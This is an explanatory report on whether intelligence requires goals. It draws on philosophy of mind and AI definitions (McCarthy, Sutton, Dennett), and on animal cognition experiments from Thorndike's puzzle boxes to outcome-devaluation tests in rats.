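# Animal Cognition and Whether Intelligence Needs Goals

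## What do "intelligence" and "goal" mean here?

Animal cognition is the study of how animals take in, store and use information, such as how a jay finds the food it hid or how a rat learns its way round a maze. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in this subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as the field devoted to building artificial animals and, for many in it, artificial persons. Neither field has settled what intelligence is. A leading definition in AI comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), which calls it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and adds that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines.

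Much of what animals do fits poorly with the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A kitten stalks a leaf, and a well-fed rat wanders through an empty maze and looks into the corners. Neither has anything evident to gain, yet many people who watch such behaviour call it intelligent. The definition may be too narrow, or the animal may have a goal that the observer has overlooked. Which explanation is right depends heavily on what counts as a goal, and people use that word for at least five different things.

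In this report, an animal or machine has cognition if it takes in, stores and uses information, whether or not anyone would call the result intelligent. Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example to experience pain or pleasure. Intelligence and sentience may often occur together, but they are different. An animal might suffer a great deal without being at all clever, and people don't take a chess program's ability to beat nearly everyone as evidence that it enjoys winning. The distinction is easy to lose because words like "want" suggest a feeling. Samir Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that an inner state can represent a goal without being a conscious thought of it, since conscious representation is only a special case. Evidence that a rat represents the food it is heading for therefore doesn't show what, if anything, the rat feels.

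### Five senses of "goal"

Biologists often use "goal" to mean evolutionary function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait or behaviour. The animal need not know about this effect. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha accepts this as shorthand for an evolutionary explanation but denies that the bee really wants anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. Function can also differ from what the animal is tracking. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they respond to light, so Wright took constant light to be the goal and a constant oxygen supply to be the function. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something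 such as avoiding predators, which would also differ from the goal.

An assigned goal comes from a designer, trainer or tester. McCarthy's definition allows for such goals. A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* gives the example of a servant, who can be intelligent in pursuing someone else's goals.

A represented goal is more demanding. It is an outcome that the system itself represents and values, and that causes it to act. In one simple mechanism Okasha describes, an inner state stands for the goal, and the system compares it with the current situation and acts to change that situation. Such an inner state would explain how a salmon can head for its home stream even when the stream has dried up and so cannot be drawing the fish toward it.

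An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. The system may or may not contain anything that corresponds to that goal.

The last term is reward, which in psychology means a signal, such as food, that makes the behaviour before it more likely. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, it is a number that the agent is trained to increase. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of that branch, describes it in a talk abstract as externally received. Some theorists identify the goal with the reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the agent's goal as maximising the reward it receives. But a behaviour does not have to aim at the reward that shaped it. A rat that often found food on the left may keep turning left out of habit, without expecting food.

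A thermostat, a chess program and a rat heading for a food cup come out differently on the five senses.

| Sense of "goal" | Thermostat | Chess program | Rat heading for a food cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary function | None; natural selection did not shape it | None, for the same reason | Feeding, which helps it survive and breed |
| Assigned goal | Hold the room at the set temperature | Win the game | Reach the cup, if the experimenter has made that the task |
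| Represented goal | Doubtful; it has a set point and little else | Arguably yes if it searches ahead for checkmate; unclear if a network picks moves directly | Possible, but the walk to the cup could be habit |
| Ascribed goal | Possible, but adds little to the mechanism | Very useful for predicting moves | Useful for predicting routes |
| Reward | None | None if programmers wrote the rules by hand; the result of each game if it learned by reinforcement | The food |

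The row for represented goals is the hardest to judge. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with an inner setting and acts on the difference, which is close to the mechanism Okasha describes, but it doesn't seem to value reaching that setting. An animal that has lost its appetite can still know where the food is, whereas a thermostat has no way to keep 20 degrees as its setting while ceasing to value it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha sets out, counts an animal's action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to whether the outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to the causal link between the action and the outcome. He argues that rats can meet both conditions, but watching a particular rat walk to a cup won't show whether it is meeting them.

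### The intentional stance

Some philosophers doubt that there is a further fact to settle. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use its material state and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we use what it was built to do and assume it works properly. In the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act sensibly given them. The physical stance is hopeless in practice against a strong chess computer, and the design stance is not much better, so a human opponent considers what a player who wanted to win would do and prepares for that.

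Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposed views of such attributions. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can make good guesses about. On the interpretationist view, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett's own view, quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), is that a true believer just is a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. This still limits which systems count as believers, because an observer cannot make the strategy predict well merely by adopting it.

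*Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses Dennett's examples to compare how simply a system can be described by its goal and by its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal description is much simpler. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and a mechanical account of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues used this comparison to calculate the probability that a system is well described as an agent rather than a device. *Towards Measuring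 Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried this only in small, simple grid worlds.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for treating the rat differently from the thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological mechanism covers exactly those cases. "It wants food" therefore groups behaviours that a purely mechanical account would treat separately. One mechanism covers all of a thermostat's behaviour, so describing it as having a goal adds no such grouping.

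Sutton built Dennett's idea into McCarthy's definition. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), he added that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Andy Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a reading note on an essay Sutton published in 2016, again uses the thermostat as an example. A resident does best to think of it as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does best to think of its parts. On this definition, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the system and partly on who is trying to understand it, and for what purpose.

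*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an online essay, observes that people use goals to predict an AI system until they understand how it works, after which it no longer seems intelligent. Its example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned a competitive video game by playing against itself. Anyone who knows how it learned can predict that it never met certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and that it will probably handle them badly. On a strict reading of Sutton's addition, the program would become less intelligent as its engineers learned more about it, which is hard to accept. Bennett's point suggests a way around this problem, since the unity in an animal's search for food remains when somebody learns more physiology.

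Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further than Sutton in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that measuring agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, requires prior choices about where the system ends and what counts as pursuing a goal. Without those choices, anything can be said to have a goal, including a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees or a rock that rolls downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has a formal version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all choices equally good. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the reward, so the investigator has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

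Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, which seems too strong. They argue for their main claim philosophically and do not prove it formally. Some candidate principles are also better than others, since one that gives the rock a goal adds no predictions to those physics already makes. They also note that observation without intervention is not enough to determine the reward. An experimenter who can change what is in the cup may learn something that cannot be learned by watching alone.

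Okasha's position is more moderate and easier to work with. He thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line divides real goals from as-if ones, but that a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side. He counts the hunting spider *Portia* among the clear cases where talk of goals misleads. *Portia* makes long detours during which it loses sight of its prey, and it seems to scan the ground beforehand as though planning a route. On the account he follows, the spider applies a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, so explaining the detour by a plan would misrepresent how the spider does it.

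### Learning from reward and learning to predict

A simple example can introduce some terms from machine learning. A program moves around a grid with food in one square. At each step it receives an observation, makes a move and gets a number, perhaps 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning changes the program's behaviour to increase the total of those numbers. The program learns by trying moves, without being told which move was correct. Its policy is the rule that determines its move in each situation. It may also have a world model, an internal structure that lets it predict what will happen, including what its own moves would cause ("left from here leads to a wall"). A program can have a good policy and no world model, so that it goes the right way but can't work out what would happen if it went the other way.

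In prediction training, by contrast, the system receives a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to what comes next, and then receives the actual continuation. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it would have given that continuation a higher probability. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, with no training by reward or instruction. Every step has a right answer, and the system's guess doesn't affect what comes next in the training text.

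Sutton considers that last feature decisive. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that without goals a thing is "just a behaving system", and that predicting the next piece of text is not a substantive goal because it does not change the world. He also doubted that language models have world models, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel disagreed with both claims. Sutton's remarks are hard to reconcile with his own earlier definition, under which whether a system has a goal depends on whether the finished system is more usefully understood in terms of outcomes or mechanisms, not on how it was trained. The answer might vary by task.

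### What makes a definition good

These definitions are better judged by how satisfactory they are than by whether they are true. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies to intelligence a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used in a similar dispute over "probability" in the mid-twentieth century. Carnap called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. Because the everyday concept is vague, there is no clear-cut fact for the replacement to match, so it cannot properly be called right or wrong. Carnap gave four criteria for judging whether one replacement is more satisfactory than another.

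The first criterion is similarity to ordinary use. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact, but nobody would accept it because it is too far from what the word usually means. The match need not be perfect, though. "Fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them because it was more useful to their science. The second criterion, exactness, requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with others in science, as when physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. The third, fruitfulness, is the power to support general laws and new predictions. The fourth, simplicity, is a reason to prefer the simpler of two definitions that do equally well on the other criteria.

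Similarity is harder to apply to intelligence than to fish, because people, including specialists, use the word "intelligence" in different ways. In *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) asked 13 neuroscientists that question. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos defined intelligence in terms of achieving a goal, and Andrew Alexander in terms of using past experience to make predictions in new situations. Dmitriy Aronov preferred to speak of adaptation, and held that all animals are equally intelligent because they are equally good at survival. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin suggest that giving some weight to success at tasks brings a definition closer to how people speak of animals and human experts. That favours McCarthy's definition, but only for behaviour where there is a task to succeed at.

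McCarthy's definition is inexact until someone specifies which sense of "goal" it uses, and whether the wandering rat counts as intelligent depends on that choice. If goals are evolutionary functions, the rat may easily qualify, since exploring could have helped its ancestors survive, but so may any well-adapted reflex. If goals are assigned, the rat shows no intelligence until a tester sets it a task. If the rat must represent its goals, experiments are needed to decide whether it qualifies, which is inconvenient but could make the definition fruitful by giving researchers something to test.

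Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. Few of the people arguing had wanted this result. The two concepts were not interchangeable, and he found no broader concept that covered both. "Intelligence" may turn out to be the same kind of word, used for both achieving goals and understanding the world.

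## Do animals count as intelligent?

The scientific dispute over animal intelligence began in the 1880s, when George Romanes, a naturalist and friend of Darwin, collected stories of clever animals and interpreted them by a method now known as introspection by analogy. The observer considers what would have gone on in his own mind if he had acted as the animal did, and infers that much the same went on in the animal's. For example, a person who reached up and opened a door latch would understand that the latch holds the door shut, so the observer concludes that a cat that does the same understands this too.

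The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a limit on such inferences, now known as Morgan's canon. He wrote that we should "in no case" interpret an animal's activity "in terms of higher psychological processes" if we can fairly interpret it by processes "which stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development". His own fox terrier could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, and Morgan had watched it learn to do this. The dog liked to push its head between the railings to look at the road, and one day it happened to do so under the latch and the gate swung open. The dog needed a good deal of practice before it went straight to the right gap. A visitor who hadn't seen it learn might have thought it understood latches.

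Morgan's canon sets the burden of proof but doesn't settle which explanation is true. Morgan later added that it permits the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. The canon's wording is still hard to apply. Deciding whether a lower process can "fairly" explain a behaviour takes judgement, because a long enough chain of lucky habits could imitate almost anything. The word "scale" assumes that mental processes can be ranked from low to high, and much of the later argument has been about whether they can.

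### Puzzle boxes and stacked crates

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought anecdotes could never be reliable evidence of animal intelligence, because people pass on only the impressive ones. Dogs get lost all the time and nobody reports it, but a dog that finds its way home across New York becomes a famous case. In 1898, Thorndike replaced the anecdotes with a test that anyone could repeat, in a study that Clark (2019) describes as a search for the origins of human mental faculties in other animals.

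Thorndike put a hungry young cat in a wooden box about 20 inches long and left food outside where the cat could see it. The door opened if the cat pulled a wire loop, turned a wooden button or pressed a lever, and the hardest boxes required three separate acts. At first the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until some movement happened to work the mechanism. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out and the escape times fell, mostly gradually and with many setbacks. Thorndike reasoned that a cat that understood what the loop did would escape quickly every time after its first success. The slow decline suggested to him that success had gradually strengthened a habit, without the cat understanding why it worked. In one box he let the cat out whenever it licked itself, and the cats soon began licking as soon as he put them in.

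The licking result supports Thorndike, but it also shows a weakness in his method, because licking had no connection to escape that a cat could understand. Some of the mechanical boxes had a similar problem. In one, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside the box, where the cat couldn't see it. A learning curve from such a box shows how cats learn an arbitrary connection, but they may deal with a visible one differently.

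Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, made this objection and set problems whose parts the animal could see all at once. In his detour problems, the animal saw food through a barrier and had to start by moving away from the food to reach it. A dog ran round in one smooth curve, though it got stuck when the food lay right against the barrier. Hens mostly rushed up and down in front of the barrier. In his best-known problem, Köhler hung fruit out of reach and left a crate in the room. A chimpanzee called Sultan jumped at the fruit, gave up and paced about, then suddenly stopped at the crate, moved it toward the fruit and jumped from it. When the fruit hung higher, some of the chimpanzees stacked crates. Köhler took the sudden, unbroken solution as the mark of insight, by which he meant seeing how the parts of the problem fitted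 together.

The chimpanzees stacked the crates badly, balancing them on their edges and climbing up anyway, and Köhler concluded that they had almost no grasp of what makes a pile stable. He also couldn't rule out that they had learned useful moves earlier, while playing with the crates. The detours are just as hard to interpret. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, cite experiments in which chicks with no relevant experience walked away from something they wanted in order to get round a barrier. Gradual learning from reward can't explain this, but it may not have required insight, because the response could have been innate, a product of natural selection.

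### Flexible problem solving

Many researchers now look for flexibility rather than a sudden solution. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher Halina describes a widely held view that an animal behaves intelligently if it can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations. She draws on two conditions from the philosopher Ellen Fridland. The animal must reach its goal, and it must be able to do so by changing its behaviour, or the processing behind it, in response to changes in the situation rather than at random.

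Halina's main example is a raven that finds food hanging from a branch on a long string. It looks the situation over, then pulls up a length of string with its beak, holds it down with a foot and repeats this until it can reach the food. The usual contrast is a digger wasp that the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre tested in the nineteenth century. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. While the wasp was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and did the same each of the forty times he repeated the trick.

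String-pulling is weaker evidence than it looks, because each pull brings the food visibly closer, which could reward the animal for pulling. Bastos and Taylor list it among the behaviours researchers still dispute. They put more weight on an experiment in which New Caledonian crows had to take one tool to the right apparatus, use it to get a second tool, and use that to get food. The crows couldn't see one part of the problem from another, so they couldn't have been responding to the sight of the next part. They planned up to three steps ahead, and Bastos and Taylor conclude that the crows must have represented what the next tool was and where it was.

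Halina accepts flexibility as a broad description of intelligent behaviour, but rejects the view, often paired with it, that some animals imagine and plan while others are mindless machines that run on instinct or association. She argues that inherited tendencies and learned associations both contribute to flexible behaviour in complicated ways. If she is right, finding that association contributed to the raven's success doesn't show that the raven is unintelligent. Morgan's canon would also have less bearing on the question than people have assumed, because it is a rule for choosing between explanations of a behaviour, while this definition is about what the behaviour achieves.

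### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that comparative psychology had not shown any species of non-human vertebrate to be more intelligent than another. According to the summary in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), he held that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates", and that forming associations accounts for most of their intelligent behaviour. He made an exception for humans, because he thought only they have a specialised capacity for language.

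Macphail knew that species get different scores on tests, but he argued that the differences may come from contextual variables, which are features of the test or the animal unrelated to intellect. A fish may do worse than a rat because it is less hungry or sees the stimuli poorly. Until an experimenter has ruled out such explanations, the default assumption remains that the species do not differ in intelligence.

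The best support for Macphail comes from a task in which an animal sees a sample picture and must then choose the matching one of two others. An animal might learn the general rule "pick the one that matches", or it might just memorise what to do for each arrangement of pictures. Testing with new pictures shows which it learned, because only the general rule carries over. Chimpanzees and monkeys passed this test, while pigeons repeatedly failed it. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe how changes to the training eliminated the pigeons' failure. One experimenter made the birds peck the sample several times before the choices appeared. Pigeons that had to peck 10 or 20 times applied the rule to new pictures, and those that pecked once or not at all did not. A second team required 20 pecks, but its pigeons still failed until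 they were trained on three pictures instead of two. Two pictures make only 4 arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise, whereas three make 12. With both changes, the pigeons' results became indistinguishable from those of monkeys.

The pigeons needed more help than the monkeys, which had managed with one response to the sample and two training pictures. Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates don't differ in kind, but do differ in how carefully the experimenter must arrange the conditions. This departs significantly from Macphail's claim that there are no quantitative differences either.

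Macphail himself saw that there is no complete list of contextual variables, so nobody can prove that they have all been dealt with. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, thinks the hypothesis is less implausible than it first appears but may be impossible to disprove. Bastos and Taylor try to solve this problem by deriving a prediction from the hypothesis. Closely related species tend to have similar senses and biases, so if contextual variables explain everything, results should diverge more as species become more distantly related. In one task, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, carries the container behind a screen and secretly leaves the reward there. An animal that sees the container come out empty should look behind the screen. Great apes, parrots and corvids (the crow family) pass, but lemurs fail, although they are much more closely related to apes than crows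 are. The lemurs can find a reward when they see it move from one hiding place to another, so they are evidently willing and able to search.

This is good evidence against Macphail, though not conclusive. Relatedness is only a rough guide to what an animal notices and cares about, and crows may happen to resemble apes in those respects. Small changes to a task can also matter a lot. In an example from Bastos and Taylor, apes that had to get food out of a tube without losing it in a trap learned much faster once they could pull the food toward them instead of pushing it away. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions a different kind of evidence. Primates learn a sorting task faster when it helps to attend to one feature and ignore the others, but pigeons do not. A general lack of hunger or poor eyesight in pigeons wouldn't easily explain that difference.

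### Separate skills and the general factor

Another way to reject Macphail's hypothesis is to say that species differ, but not along a single scale. On what Bastos and Taylor call the ecological view, each species evolves mental skills that fit its way of life, just as it evolves a suitable beak or gut. Corvids that store food do better on spatial tasks than corvids that don't, but the two groups do about equally well on a colour task. Clark's nutcrackers can remember thousands of hiding places for food, yet pinyon jays, which live in large flocks, do better than nutcrackers on tasks in which the rewarded choice switches, including spatial ones. Asking which of the two birds is more intelligent seems unlikely to teach us anything.

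People who favour this approach often conclude that the word "intelligence" adds little to "cognition". Colombo and Scarf, despite their sympathy for Macphail, would rather compare specific capacities that researchers can define and measure. Halina thinks "intelligence" is useful for directing researchers to a broad class of phenomena, but too general for detailed work.

If an animal's skills are separate, being good at one should not predict being good at another. Suppose fifty mice each do five tasks, including running a maze and telling odours apart. If the mice that do well in the maze also tend to do well with the odours, the two scores have a positive correlation. A correlation is 0 if neither score helps predict the other and 1 if they rise together perfectly. When all the correlations between tasks are positive, researchers can calculate a single factor, called *g*, that accounts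 for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. In humans it typically accounts for about 40 per cent. This factor describes differences between individuals, not the level they have all reached, so a species whose members were all equally intelligent would show no *g*.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for *g* in other animals. It was strongest in rodents, mostly mice, where *g* generally accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation and correlated with working memory, selective attention and performance on reasoning tests. One team gave 43 mice a set of learning tasks and 21 other tests, and found that fearfulness, general activity and physical ability did not explain *g*.

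The results for primates were mixed. A study of rhesus monkeys found a factor that accounted for 48 per cent of the variation, and another found *g* in 22 cotton-top tamarins. A team that tested 106 chimpanzees on a large set of physical and social tasks found no *g*, but another team, using most of the same tasks, found it in 99 chimpanzees. The first team also found no *g* in two-year-old children, although *g* is among the best-replicated findings in human psychology, so its tasks or its analysis may have been unsuited to finding it.

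Comparisons between species gave a clearer pattern. Across 62 primate species, a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variation in reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. Most studies that mixed differences between individuals with differences between species found no such factor, including *A Modular Mind?*, which used data from 99 animals of seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores are too noisy to reveal differences between species of similar ability.

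The percentages are easy to overrate because they depend partly on the number of tasks. If every pair among *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first factor in the usual calculation accounts for a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Five uncorrelated tasks would therefore still produce a factor that accounts for 20 per cent. Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of only 0.185. If five tasks all had that correlation, the first factor would account for about 35 per cent, which is well within the range for rodents, but one score would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in another. Barely related tasks can thus produce a *g* that looks substantial. Poirier concludes that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

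It is also unclear what *g* measures. In a reply to Burkart and colleagues, Arden and Zietsch (2017) argue that positive correlations among all the tasks in a set are not evidence of domain-general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that if every task depends on learning associations, differences in that one process could make the scores rise and fall together. Motivation could have the same effect, since an animal that is hungrier or calmer around the apparatus may do better on every task. The study of 43 mice partly addresses this problem, but few studies of other species measure so many possible causes. A single task may also be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, scores were only weakly related even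 across most of the tasks meant to test the same ability.

The evidence from rodents makes it unlikely that an animal's mind is only a set of unconnected skills, but it doesn't establish that mice have what people mean by intelligence. Burkart and colleagues think that minds contain both specialised skills and general abilities, and that *g* needs to be checked against other evidence, particularly in primates.

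### A human standard

It's also possible that research on animal intelligence has all along measured how closely animals resemble people. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, describe the early focus on primates as anthropocentric, or centred on humans. Researchers studied apes because they wanted to know where human intelligence came from, and so neglected much of what other animals can do. Bastos and Taylor similarly complain that research on differences in kind between minds has mostly examined what is unique to humans, and hardly ever how two other species might think differently from each other.

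The strongest version of this charge is that "intelligence" has no meaning apart from human abilities, so calling a crow intelligent means only that it does something we are proud of doing. The history gives this some support. Romanes used his own mind as the standard, and Burkart and colleagues use a definition of intelligence that psychologists wrote for people, which includes abstract thought and planning. Some animals have failed tests that involved a human demonstrator but might have passed under other conditions.

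Research on corvids has widened the range of species considered more than it has changed the standard they are judged by. Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 studies, published from 2005 onwards, of how cognition develops in these birds. Of the 33 that reported a pattern with age, 20 found improvement. The best evidence for comparing species concerns object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Young birds of several corvid species reached the last of six stages, which includes the container-and-screen task that lemurs fail. Some samples were very small, with five carrion crows in one study and five Eurasian jays in the younger group of another. The six stages also come from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of human infants, so the birds are still judged by a human standard.

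A crow that looks behind the screen has kept track of something it can't see, no matter who thought of the test, so the result isn't a human projection. The charge of projection is more convincing when it concerns which abilities people choose to test, and whether they treat those abilities as all there is to intelligence.

### Whose goal do the tests measure?

All of these positions depend on some notion of a goal, but the notion differs. Fridland's success condition concerns the animal's own goal, so a researcher who uses it needs some reason to think that the raven wants the food and is acting to get it. Macphail's argument doesn't require the animal to represent a goal, because an association can form whether or not the animal has the outcome in mind. However, the reward must be equally attractive to every species being compared, and hunger was one of the contextual variables from the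 start. Anyone who sees cognition as a set of adapted skills needs only evolutionary functions, such as storing food for the winter. The charge of anthropocentrism is largely about ascribed goals, since people readily assume that an animal has the goal they would have in its place.

The tester usually picks the goal, and it is usually food. Thorndike kept his cats in a state of almost complete hunger so that their motive would be the same on every trial. Chicks were too delicate for that, so he relied on their wish to get back to other chicks. This was sensible, and later researchers have used food for the same reasons. But a cat that stopped to investigate the box got a worse time than one that clawed straight at the loop. Researchers can't tell from a low score whether an animal is unable to solve the problem or busy with something else. A high score may come from habit, which researchers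 can check by making the food unattractive.

A few of the studies did record what animals do when no one has set them a task. The comparison of 62 primate species included reports of innovation and deception, though most of those behaviours also bring the animal some practical benefit. Several of the experiments with mice measured how much each animal explored an open space, and the mice that explored more tended to have a higher *g*. Exploring may not have made them better learners, because when researchers gave young mice extra experience of new places, the mice explored more as adults but their *g* did not change. Later work suggested that mice with a high *g* get used to stressful surroundings sooner, which would leave them freer to explore. Most test batteries would not measure this exploration, a young raven's play with a stick, or what a rat learns about a maze before anyone has put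 food in it.

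## How can one test whether an animal acts for a goal?

An animal whose behaviour regularly ends in food may not be aiming at food. A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past, and it usually catches an insect, but it may only be responding to the movement. Such a response is a reflex, which is fixed and doesn't have to be learned. A habit is learned but then works in much the same way. Earlier rewards strengthen the link between a situation and an action, so the situation sets off the action whether or not the animal has the reward in mind. Only an animal with a represented goal, in the sense set out earlier, acts because it wants the food and expects the action to produce it.

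Habits and goal-directed actions can look alike, even in people. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) mentions a diary study in which someone going to get the car out stopped on the back porch on the way and put on boots and a gardening jacket. Anyone watching would have assumed the person wanted to garden.

*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes Dickinson's two conditions for goal-directed action as a belief that the action causes the outcome and a present desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, and for the belief by changing whether the action causes it.

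### Devaluing the food

Outcome devaluation is the test for desire. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever. Each rat earned one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, by pressing, and received the other kind regardless of what it did. Each of the first 50 earned pellets took one press, and each of the next 50 took an average of nine, for a total of about 500 presses.

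The experimenters then took the lever away. They let the rats eat one kind of pellet and made them ill afterwards, until the rats refused to eat that kind. For one group, this was the kind they had earned, and for the other, it was the free kind. The experimenters then put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. Perez and Dickinson (2019) report in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that the rats that refused the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that refused the free ones.

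Both groups had been ill and both now disliked one kind of pellet, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The pellets also had to be withheld during the test, because a pellet that disgusted the rat would have punished the press and weakened even a pure habit. The lever was absent while the rats learned to dislike the pellets, so they had no chance to connect pressing with feeling sick. They must have learned separately that pressing produced this kind of pellet and that this kind was now nasty, and then combined the two.

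### Making the action useless

Passing this test doesn't show that an animal believes its action causes the food. Suppose a light always comes on before food arrives, and a pigeon pecks at the light. If the food later makes the pigeon ill, the pigeon may lose interest in the light too, even if it never believed that pecking brought the food.

In contingency degradation, the experimenter makes the outcome equally likely whether or not the animal acts. During training, a rat might have a 0.05 probability of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and zero when it doesn't. The experimenter then raises the second probability to 0.05, so pressing makes no difference. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a habit strengthened by reward should survive, but a rat that has learned what its pressing causes should press less. Free food also keeps a rat busy eating, which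 could reduce its pressing whatever it believes. To control for this, the experimenter can teach the rat two actions that earn different foods, then give away only one of the foods. A rat that has learned what each action causes should mainly give up the one that earned the food it now gets free.

An omission schedule is a harsher version in which the action prevents or delays the food. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson reviews, rats learned to press two levers for pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever and others 360. The experimenters then added sugar solution, which arrived every 30 seconds on average. Both levers still produced pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. The rats with less training began to press that lever less, while those with more training kept pressing it.

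Pigeons and chicks have failed omission tests. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon that had learned to associate a small visual signal with food. When pecking at the signal began to cancel the food, the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

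The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this position might still believe that its action works. Chicks that lost food by approaching the bowl still got some about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food comes when the animal holds back, and that getting food this way makes it return to the useless action. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that pecking produces food, though a graph of one bird can't show how typical the pattern is.

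Okasha instead objects that the test for belief demands too much. An animal might act on a belief and a desire without being able to learn that food now depends on a different action. He prefers a vaguer standard, under which behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. Heyes and Dickinson's standard may well miss some animals with goals, but Okasha's leaves more to the judgement of the observer, who may have overlooked another explanation.

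According to Perez and Dickinson, monkeys and humans have passed devaluation tests, as rats have. Failures are harder to interpret, because each experiment tests a particular action in a particular animal. A pigeon that can't stop pecking at a food signal might still do something else to get food, and a rat that passes after a little training may fail after a lot.

### How actions become habits

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets, one for each press, with rats that had earned 500 in the same way. He then paired the pellets with illness and tested the rats without pellets. The first group pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but the second group did not. The second group had also learned the aversion, since they pressed less when Adams let presses produce pellets again.

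These results suggest that repeating an action often enough turns it into a habit, but Adams's other experiments make this explanation doubtful. In one that Nelson describes, rats pressed about as many times as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. They remained sensitive to devaluation if they did this over two days, but not if they did it over ten. In another, rats became insensitive after getting most of their pellets free, with the lever out of reach. Sensitivity seems to depend on how much of the food a rat has had and over how many days, as well as on how often it has pressed.

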